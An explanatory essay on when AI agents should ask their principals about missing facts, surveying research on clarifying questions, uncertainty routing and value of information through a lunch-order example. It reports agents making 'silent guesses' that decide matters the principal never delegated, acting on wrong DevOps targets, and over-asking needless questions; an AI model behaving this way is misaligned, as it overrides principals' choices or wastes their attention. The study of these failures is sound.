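# When an AI agent should act on its own and when it should ask about facts only its principal knows

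## What the principal knows and the agent does not

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone over many steps. It is now usually a language model with access to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor. The person it acts for is its principal. Principals rarely write down everything relevant to a task, so an agent eventually reaches a decision that depends on something only its principal knows. It can then go ahead without that knowledge or find a way to get it.

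Suppose a manager tells an agent to order lunch for twenty people. The agent has the date, the address, a budget and the website of a caterer, which sells a standard menu and a plainer one without the common allergens. The manager knows whether any of the guests has a food allergy but has not said. If nobody has one, the standard menu is better. If somebody does, it may make that guest seriously ill. The request is worded the same in both cases, so an agent could complete the order and report success without noticing that there was anything to find out.

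Researchers call a request underspecified when it leaves out information the agent needs to carry it out as the principal wants. With a clarifying question, the agent asks the principal for that information before acting. If the agent is ordering food, for example, the value of asking about allergies depends on how likely an allergy is and how much harm a wrong order would do. But the agent must first notice that the information is missing.

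### Three kinds of missing knowledge

The manager may have left out a goal or a preference, such as whether the lunch should impress a client or just keep a team fed, or how much a saving matters. Some of these gaps will always remain. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare them to the gaps in contracts. Nobody can write a contract for every contingency or spell out a preferred choice for every option in a large set. They consider it an open design question when an agent should fill such a gap and when it should defer to a human.

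An allergy, by contrast, is a situational fact, meaning a fact about the case at hand that bears on the right action. An agent could understand its principal's wishes perfectly and still not know it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built planning tasks around such facts in *From Questions to Decisions*. Some are unwritten rules, some are changes since the records were made, and others correct errors in the records. For instance, a dispatcher asks for today's delivery routes but forgets to add that one driver must be back by 10:00. Across the 43 tasks, 48% of the withheld items changed a number, 25% added a constraint, 18% took something out of use, and only 9% changed the plan's goal. The researchers chose that mix, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often each gap occurs in an office, but they give some idea of how much can be missing from a request whose purpose is clear.

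In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) distinguished scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts can hold, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing of a half-idle machine, a surplus stock, or a steamer with room in the hold. Hayek argued that this knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates with whoever does. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences.

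Hayek argued against central planning and wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". With an AI agent, the person on the spot instead gives the decision to a system that is somewhere else. The system then gets that person's knowledge mainly through their active cooperation. A file of past lunch orders, a little like Hayek's statistics, may show that the team likes Thai food but contain nothing about the visitor who is coming today.

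Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and may be unable to state. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. In an earlier article, Polanyi suggested that this is because we rely on the details while attending to the whole they make up, and a detail loses the meaning it had there when we turn our full attention to it. This limits what an agent can learn by asking. A manager may see at a glance that a menu is wrong for a particular client but be unable to answer "what are your criteria?" The same manager might still react usefully to two sample menus, which is one of several ways to draw out such knowledge.

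The gaps can also be sorted by which part of the instruction is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making test tasks by deleting information from complete ones, uses four categories: goal, constraint, input and context. "List top customers" lacks a constraint, since "top" could refer to revenue or to the number of orders, and "use the latest dataset" lacks an input. These categories are useful for building tests, but for an agent in the middle of a job, it probably matters more where the answer is. The latest dataset is probably on a server, while perhaps only the manager knows about the allergy.

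### Delegation when the principal knows more

The large literature on delegation in economic theory usually assumes the opposite, that the agent knows more than the principal. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a principal who faces an "informed but biased agent". The principal commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks its favourite. The concern is that the agent will use its better information for its own ends.

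An agent ordering lunch can have no bias, wanting only what its principal wants, and still not know what to order. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the function that determines it. Because they share the payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so neither needs a contract.

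*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reversal in finance, where the question is now how the principals' knowledge reaches the agent rather than how the principal finds out what the agent knows. A client tells a wealth manager about their circumstances, the manager instructs an AI system, and information can be lost at either step. Kurz and colleagues simulated eight decision states drawn from four invented client mandates. When the system did not receive the client's liabilities, two of its choices broke the client's liquidity requirements, although the optimiser had followed its instructions exactly.

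They also prove a result that applies well beyond banking. Suppose two states of the world give the system exactly the same input, and no single choice is best in both. A rule that uses only that input can guarantee the best choice in at most one of them, because it makes the same choice in both or, if it is randomised, chooses with the same odds. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't depend on the limits of current models. Even an arbitrarily capable agent that has only the manager's one-sentence request will order the same lunch, or choose among lunches with the same odds, whether or not a guest is allergic.

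The agent needs to ask only if no single choice is a best choice in both states. If the plainer menu cost the same and everyone liked it just as well, it would meet that standard, and the agent could order it without asking the manager.

The principal and the agent can also each know something the other does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has sensed a failing shelf bracket its supervisor cannot see, while only the supervisor knows how to weigh speed against safety.

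Inside organisations, the nearest parallel is the model in Garicano (2000), *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to specialists, whose time is limited. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, add that teaching everyone everything would be very costly, so workers ask for directions on less routine tasks. Cheaper communication lets each expert handle more of these tasks, which makes the workers' own knowledge matter less. Much of this applies when the agent is the worker and the principal is the specialist. The principal's attention is scarce, so the agent should use it only for exceptions.

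Garicano's model fits this case only loosely. A worker in the model learns that a problem is too hard by failing to solve it, but the agent can place a lunch order without difficulty, so it gets no such sign that it needs help. Garicano's specialist also solves a problem that takes skill, whereas the agent needs one fact from someone who may well be worse than it is at comparing caterers. Finally, expertise is worth concentrating in a few people because it can be reused, while knowing who is coming to lunch today helps little with next month's lunch.

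### Four things the agent can do

The agent can guess, either by assuming the most likely state of affairs or by choosing the action that would do the least damage if wrong. This is sensible when the guess is nearly always right or a mistake would do little harm. But guessing means deciding something on the principal's behalf, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out with the instruction "give Sarah a bonus", which doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why. An agent that fills in those details from defaults makes three decisions that the principal didn't delegate to it.

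It can look the fact up. The invitation replies or the notes from last year's event might mention an allergy. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the arithmetic of such a search. Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records at all, and α the probability that one pass through them finds it if it is there. After k failed passes, the next one succeeds with probability

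q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the first pass succeeds 30% of the time, a second pass after one failure about 17%, and a third after two failures about 8%. Each failure is evidence that there is nothing to find, so at some point the agent should stop looking. Wang and colleagues assume that a successful search returns the right answer, which is generous given the outdated and mistaken records that Tang and colleagues describe. Missing information is also hard to interpret, since a guest list that mentions no allergies may mean that no guest has one or that nobody asked.

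The agent can act provisionally and accept correction. If the caterer allows changes until ten o'clock, the agent can place the order, send the manager the menu and wait for an objection. When the menu is fine, this takes less of the manager's time than a question would. When it is wrong, the agent relies on the manager to look in time and explain what is wrong, and people don't reliably explain. In sessions that Tang and colleagues ran with 19 participants playing the person who holds the facts, 43% of replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. The agent then has to work out what to change.

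The agent can also ask its principal. While it waits, it can keep searching the records and do any work that does not depend on the answer, such as checking delivery times. The model of Wang and colleagues allows for all of this but not for guessing, because it counts a task as complete only once a search or the human has supplied the missing requirement. The model is therefore a good guide to whether the agent should search or ask, but it cannot help decide whether the agent should guess.

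An agent that asks about allergies needs a fact, whereas one that requests permission already knows what it means to do and needs someone to authorise it. *Designing for Doubt* separates the two. When a field is missing, the agent should ask a question that names the field. Before a high-impact action, it should send an approval request that names the action and its key details. Policy, rather than the model's reading of the request, should settle which actions count as high-impact. An agent can get permission without getting the fact it needs. A manager who receives "Standard menu for twenty, within budget: approve?" may check the price and approve the order without thinking about allergies.

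An agent can also hand over the decision itself. Asking "Which menu would you like?" may draw on the manager's knowledge, but the manager then has to read both menus, which is the work that delegation was supposed to save. People call all of these escalation, because in each case the agent puts a matter to its principal instead of settling it alone, whether or not the rest of the work continues in the meantime. In research on clarifying questions, the agent escalates to obtain a fact.

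### Asking too much and asking too little

An agent over-asks when it asks a question whose answer isn't worth the interruption, and under-asks when it fails to ask one whose answer is. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: the principal has to switch between tasks, the work is delayed, and trust declines when questions pile up. They argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks.

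The models that Pu and colleagues tested in early 2026 sometimes asked too much and sometimes too little. The researchers let each agent question a simulated user, a language model that played the principal and had the information withheld from the agent. Another language model judged the trials in which the agent asked something. It flagged over-asking in 38% of these trials for GPT-5.2 and under-asking in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%. The under-asking figures are probably too low because they exclude trials in which the agent never asked. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on one set of coding tasks.

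In a chat, a wrong guess and a needless question both do little harm. The user sees the wrong guess in the next reply and can correct it in a line, while a needless question takes only a few seconds to answer because the user is already looking at the screen. This changes when an agent works unwatched for hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) says that as autonomy rises, users have fewer chances to step in before actions take effect, and may regain control only when consequential actions are already under way or finished.

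Over a long run, a wrong assumption also has time to affect later work. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that autonomy removes the person who would have checked a step, that unchecked errors compound over a long run, and that the agent hides the evidence when it compresses its own history. An agent that guesses the wrong time zone for a sales report in its first hour may base every later total on that guess, and by the evening there may be no record that it guessed.

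Unnecessary questions cause longer delays for much the same reason: the principal has gone off to do something else. If the principal checks in every three hours, a question that comes up just after a visit can hold up the work that depends on it for nearly three hours. The principal may also be looking after several agents at once. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two coding agents that have both stopped to wait for the same person. One is working on a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the discount rule was already in the project's tests and the person answers that question first, the sales report is delayed unnecessarily.

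## Detecting that a decision depends on the principal's knowledge

Language-model agents mostly act through tool calls. The model names a function, such as one that places an order, and fills in its parameters, such as the date, address and menu. The agent can therefore inspect the proposed call before it runs.

### Empty and guessed parameters

A tool's definition marks which parameters are required, so an ordinary program can detect when one is empty without relying on the model's judgement. If the manager never gave an address, the program can stop the order. *AskToAct* (2025) creates practice cases of this kind by removing parameters from complete requests and pairing each gap with a question whose answer would restore the original value.

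Guesses are harder to catch because a model can fill every field with something plausible, and a guessed value looks the same as a known one. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied this in DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. Across 69 families of tasks, it varied how clearly the instruction identified its target while keeping the correct safe action the same. Unclear targets were the main reason widely used coding agents acted on the wrong thing. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect.

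Catching a guess requires knowing where each value came from. A checker could flag any value that did not come from the request, a record the agent has read, or a default the principal has accepted. It also helps to know which other values were possible. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues calculate uncertainty over a tool's parameters and their possible values, keeping what the user wants separate from what the model predicts. If the caterer offers two delivery slots and nothing in the request favours either, the principal's choice is still unknown even though the model has already written "12:00".

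This kind of check works best for facts that have their own field. The caterer's form has a field for the menu but none for allergies. An agent can complete the form without asking about them by entering "standard menu" and citing the budget as its reason.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The model can also output an estimate of its uncertainty. In the simplest version, it gives each action a confidence between 0 and 1, and the agent asks when the number falls below a threshold. But a hard task and an unclear request can both produce a low number. Picking one shirt from forty similar ones is difficult even if the customer has described it exactly, and in that case the agent should keep looking. If the customer only said "find me a shirt", the agent should ask for the size.

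*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model report two numbers. Action confidence is how likely the chosen action is to help, given the model's current understanding of the task. Request uncertainty is 0 if the user has fully specified the goal, 0.5 if the goal leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The model reports and explains its request uncertainty before it picks an action, and it must ask the user if that number is 0.5 or higher.

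Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after deleting details from half of the tasks. One household instruction became "put something in container". Matsnev measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's requests for clarification that were warranted) with recall (the share of underspecified tasks on which it asked). Replacing a single confidence number with the two-number version raised the mean F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks.

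These gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks. Because half of the tasks were underspecified, that agent would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The household score is barely higher than that, and the shopping score is well below it. F1 doesn't count correct decisions not to ask, so accuracy is probably the fairer measure. Mean accuracy was 68% on the household tasks but 49% on the shopping tasks, where always asking or never asking would score about 50%.

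The right threshold also depends on the model. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about 62% of the underspecified requests with a threshold of 0.25, 48% with 0.5 and 4% with 0.75, whereas DeepSeek-v3.2 had its best F1 at 0.75. The models' reported confidence in their actions was systematically higher than their success rate, so it can't be used as a probability without correction. Reporting two numbers instead of one may also slightly reduce success, which fell from 28.6% to 27.0% averaged over all models and tests. Matsnev found failures in which the agent had reasoned at length about whether the goal was underspecified and then only briefly about the action.

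### Comparing several readings of the request

An agent can have the model interpret a request several times and check whether the interpretations lead to different actions, instead of asking the model whether the request is ambiguous. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, use this idea in a system called PROUR (proactive uncertainty routing), which decides at each step whether the agent should act, ask the user or look something up.

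PROUR first has a model read the conversation so far and write down one plausible interpretation of the user's goal. It repeats this independently until it has five interpretations. For each one, the model then proposes four possible next actions, each consisting of a tool and its arguments. PROUR pools the valid proposals, removes duplicates, and has the model score every remaining action under every interpretation. The scores give a probability distribution over the next action for each interpretation.

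Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For a distribution p over actions a, it is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

in bits. It is 0 when one action is certain and 1 when two actions are equally likely. Write p_k for the distribution under reading k, K for the number of readings, and p̄ for the average of the K distributions. Then

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)] + (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The left side is the total uncertainty over the next action. The term in square brackets is the disagreement between readings, which is 0 only when every reading gives the same distribution. The last term is the average uncertainty within each reading. The equation is trivial as algebra, since it subtracts a quantity and adds it back, so its interest lies in how Li and colleagues interpret the two terms. They take disagreement between readings to be missing information that the user should supply, and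 uncertainty within readings to be missing information that tools should supply.

Suppose the manager writes "order lunch for the team", which could mean the 20 people in sales or the 40 in the whole department. The agent is certain to order 20 lunches under the first reading and 40 under the second. Averaging the two readings gives an even split between 20 and 40, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. Neither reading has any uncertainty of its own, so the whole bit comes from disagreement between them, and the agent should ask which team the manager means.

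Now suppose the number is settled, but the lunch may be meant to impress a client or just to keep people fed. Under either reading, the agent is evenly split between the standard menu and the plainer one because it doesn't know about allergies. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but both readings give the same probabilities, so disagreement is 0 and the whole bit is uncertainty within the readings. Asking what the lunch is for wouldn't help the agent choose, so PROUR has it look for evidence about allergies, perhaps in the invitation replies.

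In most real cases, the uncertainty comes partly from not knowing which reading of the request is correct and partly from not knowing which action is best under a given reading. If two readings are equally likely, and one gives 90% to one action while the other gives 90% to the alternative, each source accounts for about half of the one bit of total uncertainty.

| Probability of the first action under reading A | Under reading B | Total | Disagreement | Within readings | PROUR's choice |
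|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | Ask |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Look it up |
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | Ask first |

With the default model, if disagreement exceeds 0.25, PROUR asks the user. If it doesn't, and the uncertainty within readings exceeds 0.20, PROUR looks for evidence. Otherwise the agent acts. PROUR considers asking before looking for evidence because what to look up can depend on the goal. Checking seats on every flight is of little use until the agent knows what a customer means by "later".

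Samples can also differ because the model made mistakes. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method for programming tasks, writes several programs from the same request and asks a question when their behaviour differs, even if the difference comes from a bug. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CONTRA* that on average only 17% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched a new item on a benchmark's list of questions worth asking.

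CONTRA starts with a candidate question and two plausible answers to it. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for the same answer produce it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. Averaged over four models, 45% of the questions it asked matched the list, and it found 38% of the listed questions, compared with 28% for ClarifyGPT.

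In a test with GPT-5-mini, running the programs raised CONTRA's precision from 28% to 36% but lowered its recall from 39% to 35%. Few other kinds of agent can try out both answers so easily. For example, an agent that orders lunch can predict that an allergy would change the menu, but it can't serve both menus and compare the results.

None of these measures accounts for the stakes. A 50/50 guess between two nearly identical sandwiches carries a full bit of uncertainty, even though the choice hardly matters. The agent therefore still has to estimate the value of information, which is how much an answer would improve its decision.

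### How PROUR did on customer-service tasks

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on τ-bench, in which an agent uses database tools to serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. They also had GPT-5.5 label the steps in old τ-bench conversations by where any missing information could be found, then checked and corrected the labels. Of the 19,022 steps that involved some uncertainty, they classed 89.1% as uncertainty about the world, which records, tools, policy, calculation or the conversation so far could resolve, and 10.9% as uncertainty about the user's intentions or preferences.

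The proportions depend heavily on the setting, and a personal assistant arranging a lunch would probably see a different mix. In τ-bench, the agent has access to shop and airline databases of orders and bookings. The largest category, with 6,438 steps, is identifying the right customer, booking or item. Checks on the agent's own work, such as whether it added up a fare correctly or finished everything the customer asked for, make up about 16% of the total.

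Li and colleagues then ran the whole system on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent. They also ran three reduced versions. The first could ask but not look things up through PROUR's separate verifier. The second could use the verifier but not ask. In the third, a prompted model chose between acting, asking and looking things up without calculating entropy. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and the average number of steps.

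| Version | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Asking only | 24.3 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| Verifier only | 15.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Prompted choice | 23.5 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 23.4 |
| Full PROUR | 27.0 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 21.3 |

The best earlier method that they re-ran, Ask-before-Plan, averaged 23.6%. The parameter-based method of Suri and colleagues averaged 21.1% with the same small model.

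Asking alone raised the base agent's average by almost 8 percentage points, and the verifier alone raised it by about 5.5, even though nearly nine in ten of the gaps counted were about the world rather than facts only the principal knew. One reason may be that the base agent could already use the ordinary database tools, so the verifier added less. Whatever the reason, the number of gaps of each kind is a poor guide to how much filling them matters.

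The entropy calculation itself added 2.4 points over the prompted choice, a modest gain on 165 tasks, each run three times. On the airline tasks, the verifier-only version had one more successful run out of 150 than the full system. A separate test of 240 labelled airline steps provides better evidence for the calculation. PROUR's choices had an average F1 of 74% across the three options, compared with 54% for the prompted model's. PROUR also helped a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raising its success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

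As with self-reported uncertainty, the thresholds have to be set for each model. The best values for GLM-4-32B were 0.20 and 0.08, and replacing Qwen's thresholds with these raised success from 33.3% to 37.0%. PROUR also takes 30 model calls per decision. Limiting it to 16 calculations per conversation cut the average time from 697 to 559 seconds without lowering success.

### Facts about the world that only the principal knows

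PROUR doesn't separate what an agent is unsure about from where it can find the answer. It estimates whether the agent is unsure about the goal or the facts, and its routing rule assumes that the user knows the goal and that tools can find the facts. A guest's allergy is a fact, but if the guest mentioned it only to the manager in conversation, there is no record for a tool to find. Scale AI, the company behind the HiL-Bench test, expects that "there will always be context in someone's head".

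Li and colleagues set and tested the thresholds on steps labelled under the same assumption. The labelling instructions class every missing concrete fact as world-side, even when the agent needs the user to give an order number, an email address or a zip code. But if the customer hasn't yet said who they are, the agent can't use the database to find out which customer it is talking to. PROUR's verifier, which has read-only tools and must cite evidence, is told to reply "insufficient evidence" when it can't find an answer. A router can therefore score well against these labels while sending some questions to a source that can't answer them.

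On τ-bench the damage is limited, because the agent can still ask for an email address in an ordinary reply, which PROUR counts as acting. Customer-service agents routinely ask for such details, but nobody routinely asks about a change the manager made this morning. In the lunch example, the agent is split between two menus under every reading, so disagreement stays at 0 and PROUR keeps choosing the verifier. Its rule has no provision for asking the user when a search fails.

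The result also depends on what the model writes into its readings. Suppose one reading is "order lunch for a team that includes someone with an allergy" and the other is "order lunch for a team with no allergies". Each reading now makes one menu certain, so the whole bit of uncertainty becomes disagreement between the readings. PROUR therefore asks the manager, even though the agent knows no more than before. PROUR's prompt makes this less likely by telling the model to infer the goal without assuming information that nobody has provided.

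Matsnev cites a more general version of this point from Kirchhof and colleagues, who argue that the standard division of uncertainty into reducible and irreducible breaks down for agents that can ask follow-up questions. The same uncertainty can count as irreducible because the agent can't resolve it now, or as reducible because one question would resolve it. Li and colleagues describe their two terms as working labels for the source of an answer. The labels are reliable when the facts are recorded in databases and only people's wishes are not.

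An obvious fix is to add a step after the search. If the verifier finds nothing and the agent is still unsure what to do next, it treats the fact as one the principal may know and considers asking. Wang and colleagues' search formula could help the agent decide when to stop searching. The added step would have caught the allergy, but it wouldn't catch an outdated record, because the search would appear to have succeeded.

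### What the principal's history can supply

An agent can infer some facts its principal hasn't stated from what the principal did before. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell which ones. Each agent had a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a log of 3,051 past events in the life of one invented person, and could ask a simulated user questions. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out details, and the researchers labelled every missing detail as either inferable from the log or available only by asking.

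One task is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations, so asking which one would waste the user's time. It has to ask how many people are coming and at what time, because past reservations don't show that.

Agents were far better at operating the phone than at noticing what they didn't know. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but completed only 47.7% of tasks entirely as the user wanted. It asked for 44.3% of the details it could get only by asking, and the other six models asked for 11% to 26%. Depending on the model, 23% to 40% of the requests for information were unnecessary because the answer could be inferred, was irrelevant, or had already been requested.

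Ning and colleagues examined failed attempts by two of the models and found two ways of missing an ask-only detail. In a "silent guess", the agent recognises that a value is missing and picks one anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often raised the possibility of asking in its reasoning, then argued for a guess instead. In a "silent default", the agent never treats the value as a choice. For example, when asked to book a round trip, one agent accepted the dates the app had filled in. A check for empty fields would miss both kinds of failure. A better detector would help only with silent defaults, because an agent that guesses has already detected the gap.

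Giving agents more history helped them infer details. With the 50 most relevant events from the log, Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of the inferable details right, up from 35%. But as the history grew, the share of ask-only details that it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Perhaps a longer record makes it easier to find apparent support for a guess. For example, six past dinners for two are a reason to expect a table for two tomorrow, but they aren't evidence about whether the user's parents are in town.

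Agents asked 2.3 times as often when the option the user normally preferred was unavailable. An agent can see on the screen that a restaurant is fully booked, but if it doesn't know the party size, the form gives no error as long as the field contains a number.

The researchers also tried telling agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting work. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 requested 85.0% of ask-only details, up from 25.7%, and completed 53.8% of tasks correctly, up from 39.2%. However, its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so more than half of its requests were now unnecessary. The model could evidently find most of these gaps when told to look, but it was much worse at distinguishing them from details it could have inferred.

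iPrefBench probably makes that distinction easier than real life does. Where the log gave weak or mixed evidence for a preference, reviewers edited it until the preference was clear. Real histories contain plenty of evidence that suggests an answer without settling it, and people change. Even in the benchmark, agents made more mistakes when the user's recent choices had departed from an older habit.

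### Giving detection to a separate agent

An agent busy carrying out a plan may be slow to notice that the plan depends on a guess. *Ask or Assume?* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, splits the work between two agents. One navigates and edits the code, and the other, the intent agent, reads the record of the task so far and looks for signs that the request is underspecified.

They tested the design on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, after removing information from the issue descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the issues, and a single agent that could also ask questions resolved 61.2%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the study for programmers, reports that the model resolved 54.8% when it couldn't ask and 70.4% when it had the full descriptions. So the pair recovered about 94% of the drop caused by removing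 the information, and the single agent about 41%.

The pair asked questions on 69% of the tasks. It resolved 77% of the remaining tasks, about the same as the agent that couldn't ask, which suggests that it mostly didn't ask when the issue was easy. But the split doesn't guarantee that a pair will ask so selectively. According to the same summary, a pair running on Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of tasks, almost nine on each, and resolved the same 69.4%.

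The design looked much weaker when Fang and colleagues tested it on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with a list of the questions an agent should ask. Averaged over four models, the intent-agent design asked 24% of the listed questions, compared with 19% for a single agent with a plain prompt. However, only 33% of the design's questions were on the list, compared with 42% of the single agent's.

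The two results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things. SWE-bench counts an issue as resolved if the code works, even if the agent guessed at missing details. ClarifyCodeBench scores the agent's questions, and many of the gaps it tests may have little effect on whether the code works. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA more than doubled the share of listed questions found compared with the plain prompt, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%.

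### Possibilities the model never generates

All of these methods depend on something prompting the model to consider the missing fact. If the model never considers allergies, it reports low request uncertainty and confidently chooses the standard menu under all five of its readings. Total uncertainty is then 0, so under PROUR the agent places the order. The calculation gives the same result whether the agent has ruled out an allergy or never considered one.

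Generating more samples from the same model helps only up to a point. When Fang and colleagues had models propose questions in repeated rounds, the share of listed questions found rose quickly and levelled off after about four rounds. A separate reviewer can add possibilities the first agent left out, even if it runs on the same model. In 40 tasks from real Python projects, the researchers compared the decisions that Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, mentioned in its final report with those that a separate run of Opus 5 found from the request and code changes alone. Of 262 decisions, 116 were only in the separate review, 89 only in the agent's report, and 57 in both.

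The two lists overlap so little that both probably missed many decisions. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate catches, and the same method gives about 440 decisions here, including about 180 on neither list. This estimate is rough. The lists were merged by comparing their wording, so some decisions may be counted twice, which would make the estimate too high. But the same model produced both lists, and if it tends to overlook the same decisions each time, the estimate is too low.

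## Weighing a question by its effect on the decision

An agent that has noticed a possible allergy still has to decide whether to ask the manager about it. Decision theory offers a rule that takes the stakes into account. The agent works out how much better it could expect to do by hearing the answer before deciding. If that gain outweighs the time and attention the question would take from the principal and the delay to the work, the agent asks.

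### Deriving the rule

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* to help business statisticians decide whether to run an experiment before committing to an act. A question to the principal fits their scheme, with asking as the experiment and the reply as its outcome. Raiffa and Schlaifer distinguish terminal analysis, choosing an act once the outcome is known, from preposterior analysis, deciding beforehand whether the experiment is worth running. Preposterior analysis finds the best act for each possible outcome, then averages the values of those acts, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

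In symbols, let θ be the true state of affairs, b(θ) the agent's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each state, and U(θ, a) the worth of action a in state θ. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Suppose it asks a question q instead. With probability p(y) it hears the answer y, which changes its belief to b_y, and it then takes whichever action is best under the new belief. The value of information is what it can expect after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus what it can expect now:

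VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent should ask a question if the expected improvement in its decision from knowing the answer (the value of information) outweighs the burden of interrupting the principal. *Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966) developed the same idea, and recent work on language-model agents draws on it.

Subtracting c makes sense only if c is in the same unit as the outcome, and if twice as much of that unit is worth twice as much to the principal. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought this held well enough in many practical problems, including some where money isn't the main concern. For example, if an act brings a serious administrative annoyance, they suggest working out how much cash the decision maker would pay to avoid it. One could price an interruption the same way.

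Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of information is never negative for an agent that interprets answers correctly, because it can always do what it would have done without the answer. The value is zero when the same action remains best whatever the principal replies.

### The lunch order in numbers

Suppose the standard menu is worth 100 to the manager if nobody has an allergy and −300 if somebody does, while the safe menu is worth 80 either way. The agent puts the chance of an allergy at 10%. Without asking, the standard menu has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, so the agent would order the safe menu and get 80. If the agent asks first, and the manager always knows the answer, it orders the standard menu 90% of the time and the safe menu 10% of the time. The expected value is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, so the question is worth 98 − 80 = 18.

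| Chance of an allergy | Uncertainty | Standard menu now | Safe menu now | After the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 92 | 80 | 99.6 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 80 | 80 | 99 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 60 | 80 | 98 | 18 |
| 50% | 1 bit | −100 | 80 | 90 | 10 |

The question is worth most when the chance that somebody has an allergy is 5%, where the two menus tie. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, but the question is worth only 10 there, because an answer helps only if it changes the order. At 50% the agent would order the safe menu without asking. If it learns that nobody has an allergy, it can switch and gain 20, but that happens only half the time. At 10% it happens nine times out of ten. At 2% the agent would order the standard menu, so the answer helps only if somebody does have an allergy. Switching then gains 380, the difference between −300 and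 80, but this happens only one time in fifty.

A more dangerous allergy doesn't always make the question more valuable. If the harm were −3,000 instead of −300, the question would still be worth 18 at a 10% chance, because the agent would order the safe menu without asking in either case. At a 0.5% chance, the question's value would rise from 1.9 to 15.4. More severe harm therefore makes it worth asking about less likely allergies, but with these menus no question about allergies can be worth more than 20, the difference in value between the standard and safe menus. An agent has less reason to ask when it has a decent fallback. If the only alternative to the standard menu were no lunch at all, worth 0, the question would be worth 30 at a 10% chance and 75 at 25%, with the harm at the original −300.

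So far the manager has always known the answer. Suppose the manager forgets half of real allergies and says there are none. If the chance of an allergy before asking is 10%, a "no" lowers it to 5.3%, just above the 5% at which the two menus are equally good. The agent orders the safe menu whatever it hears, so asking is worth 0. If the manager forgets one allergy in five, a "no" lowers the chance to 2.2%, so the agent can order the standard menu and asking is worth 10.4.

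Whether an unreliable source is useful depends partly on what the agent would do without it. When the chance of an allergy is 2%, the manager who forgets half of all allergies is still worth asking. The agent would otherwise order the standard menu, so a "yes" would change its order. The question is worth 3.8, half as much as with a reliable manager.

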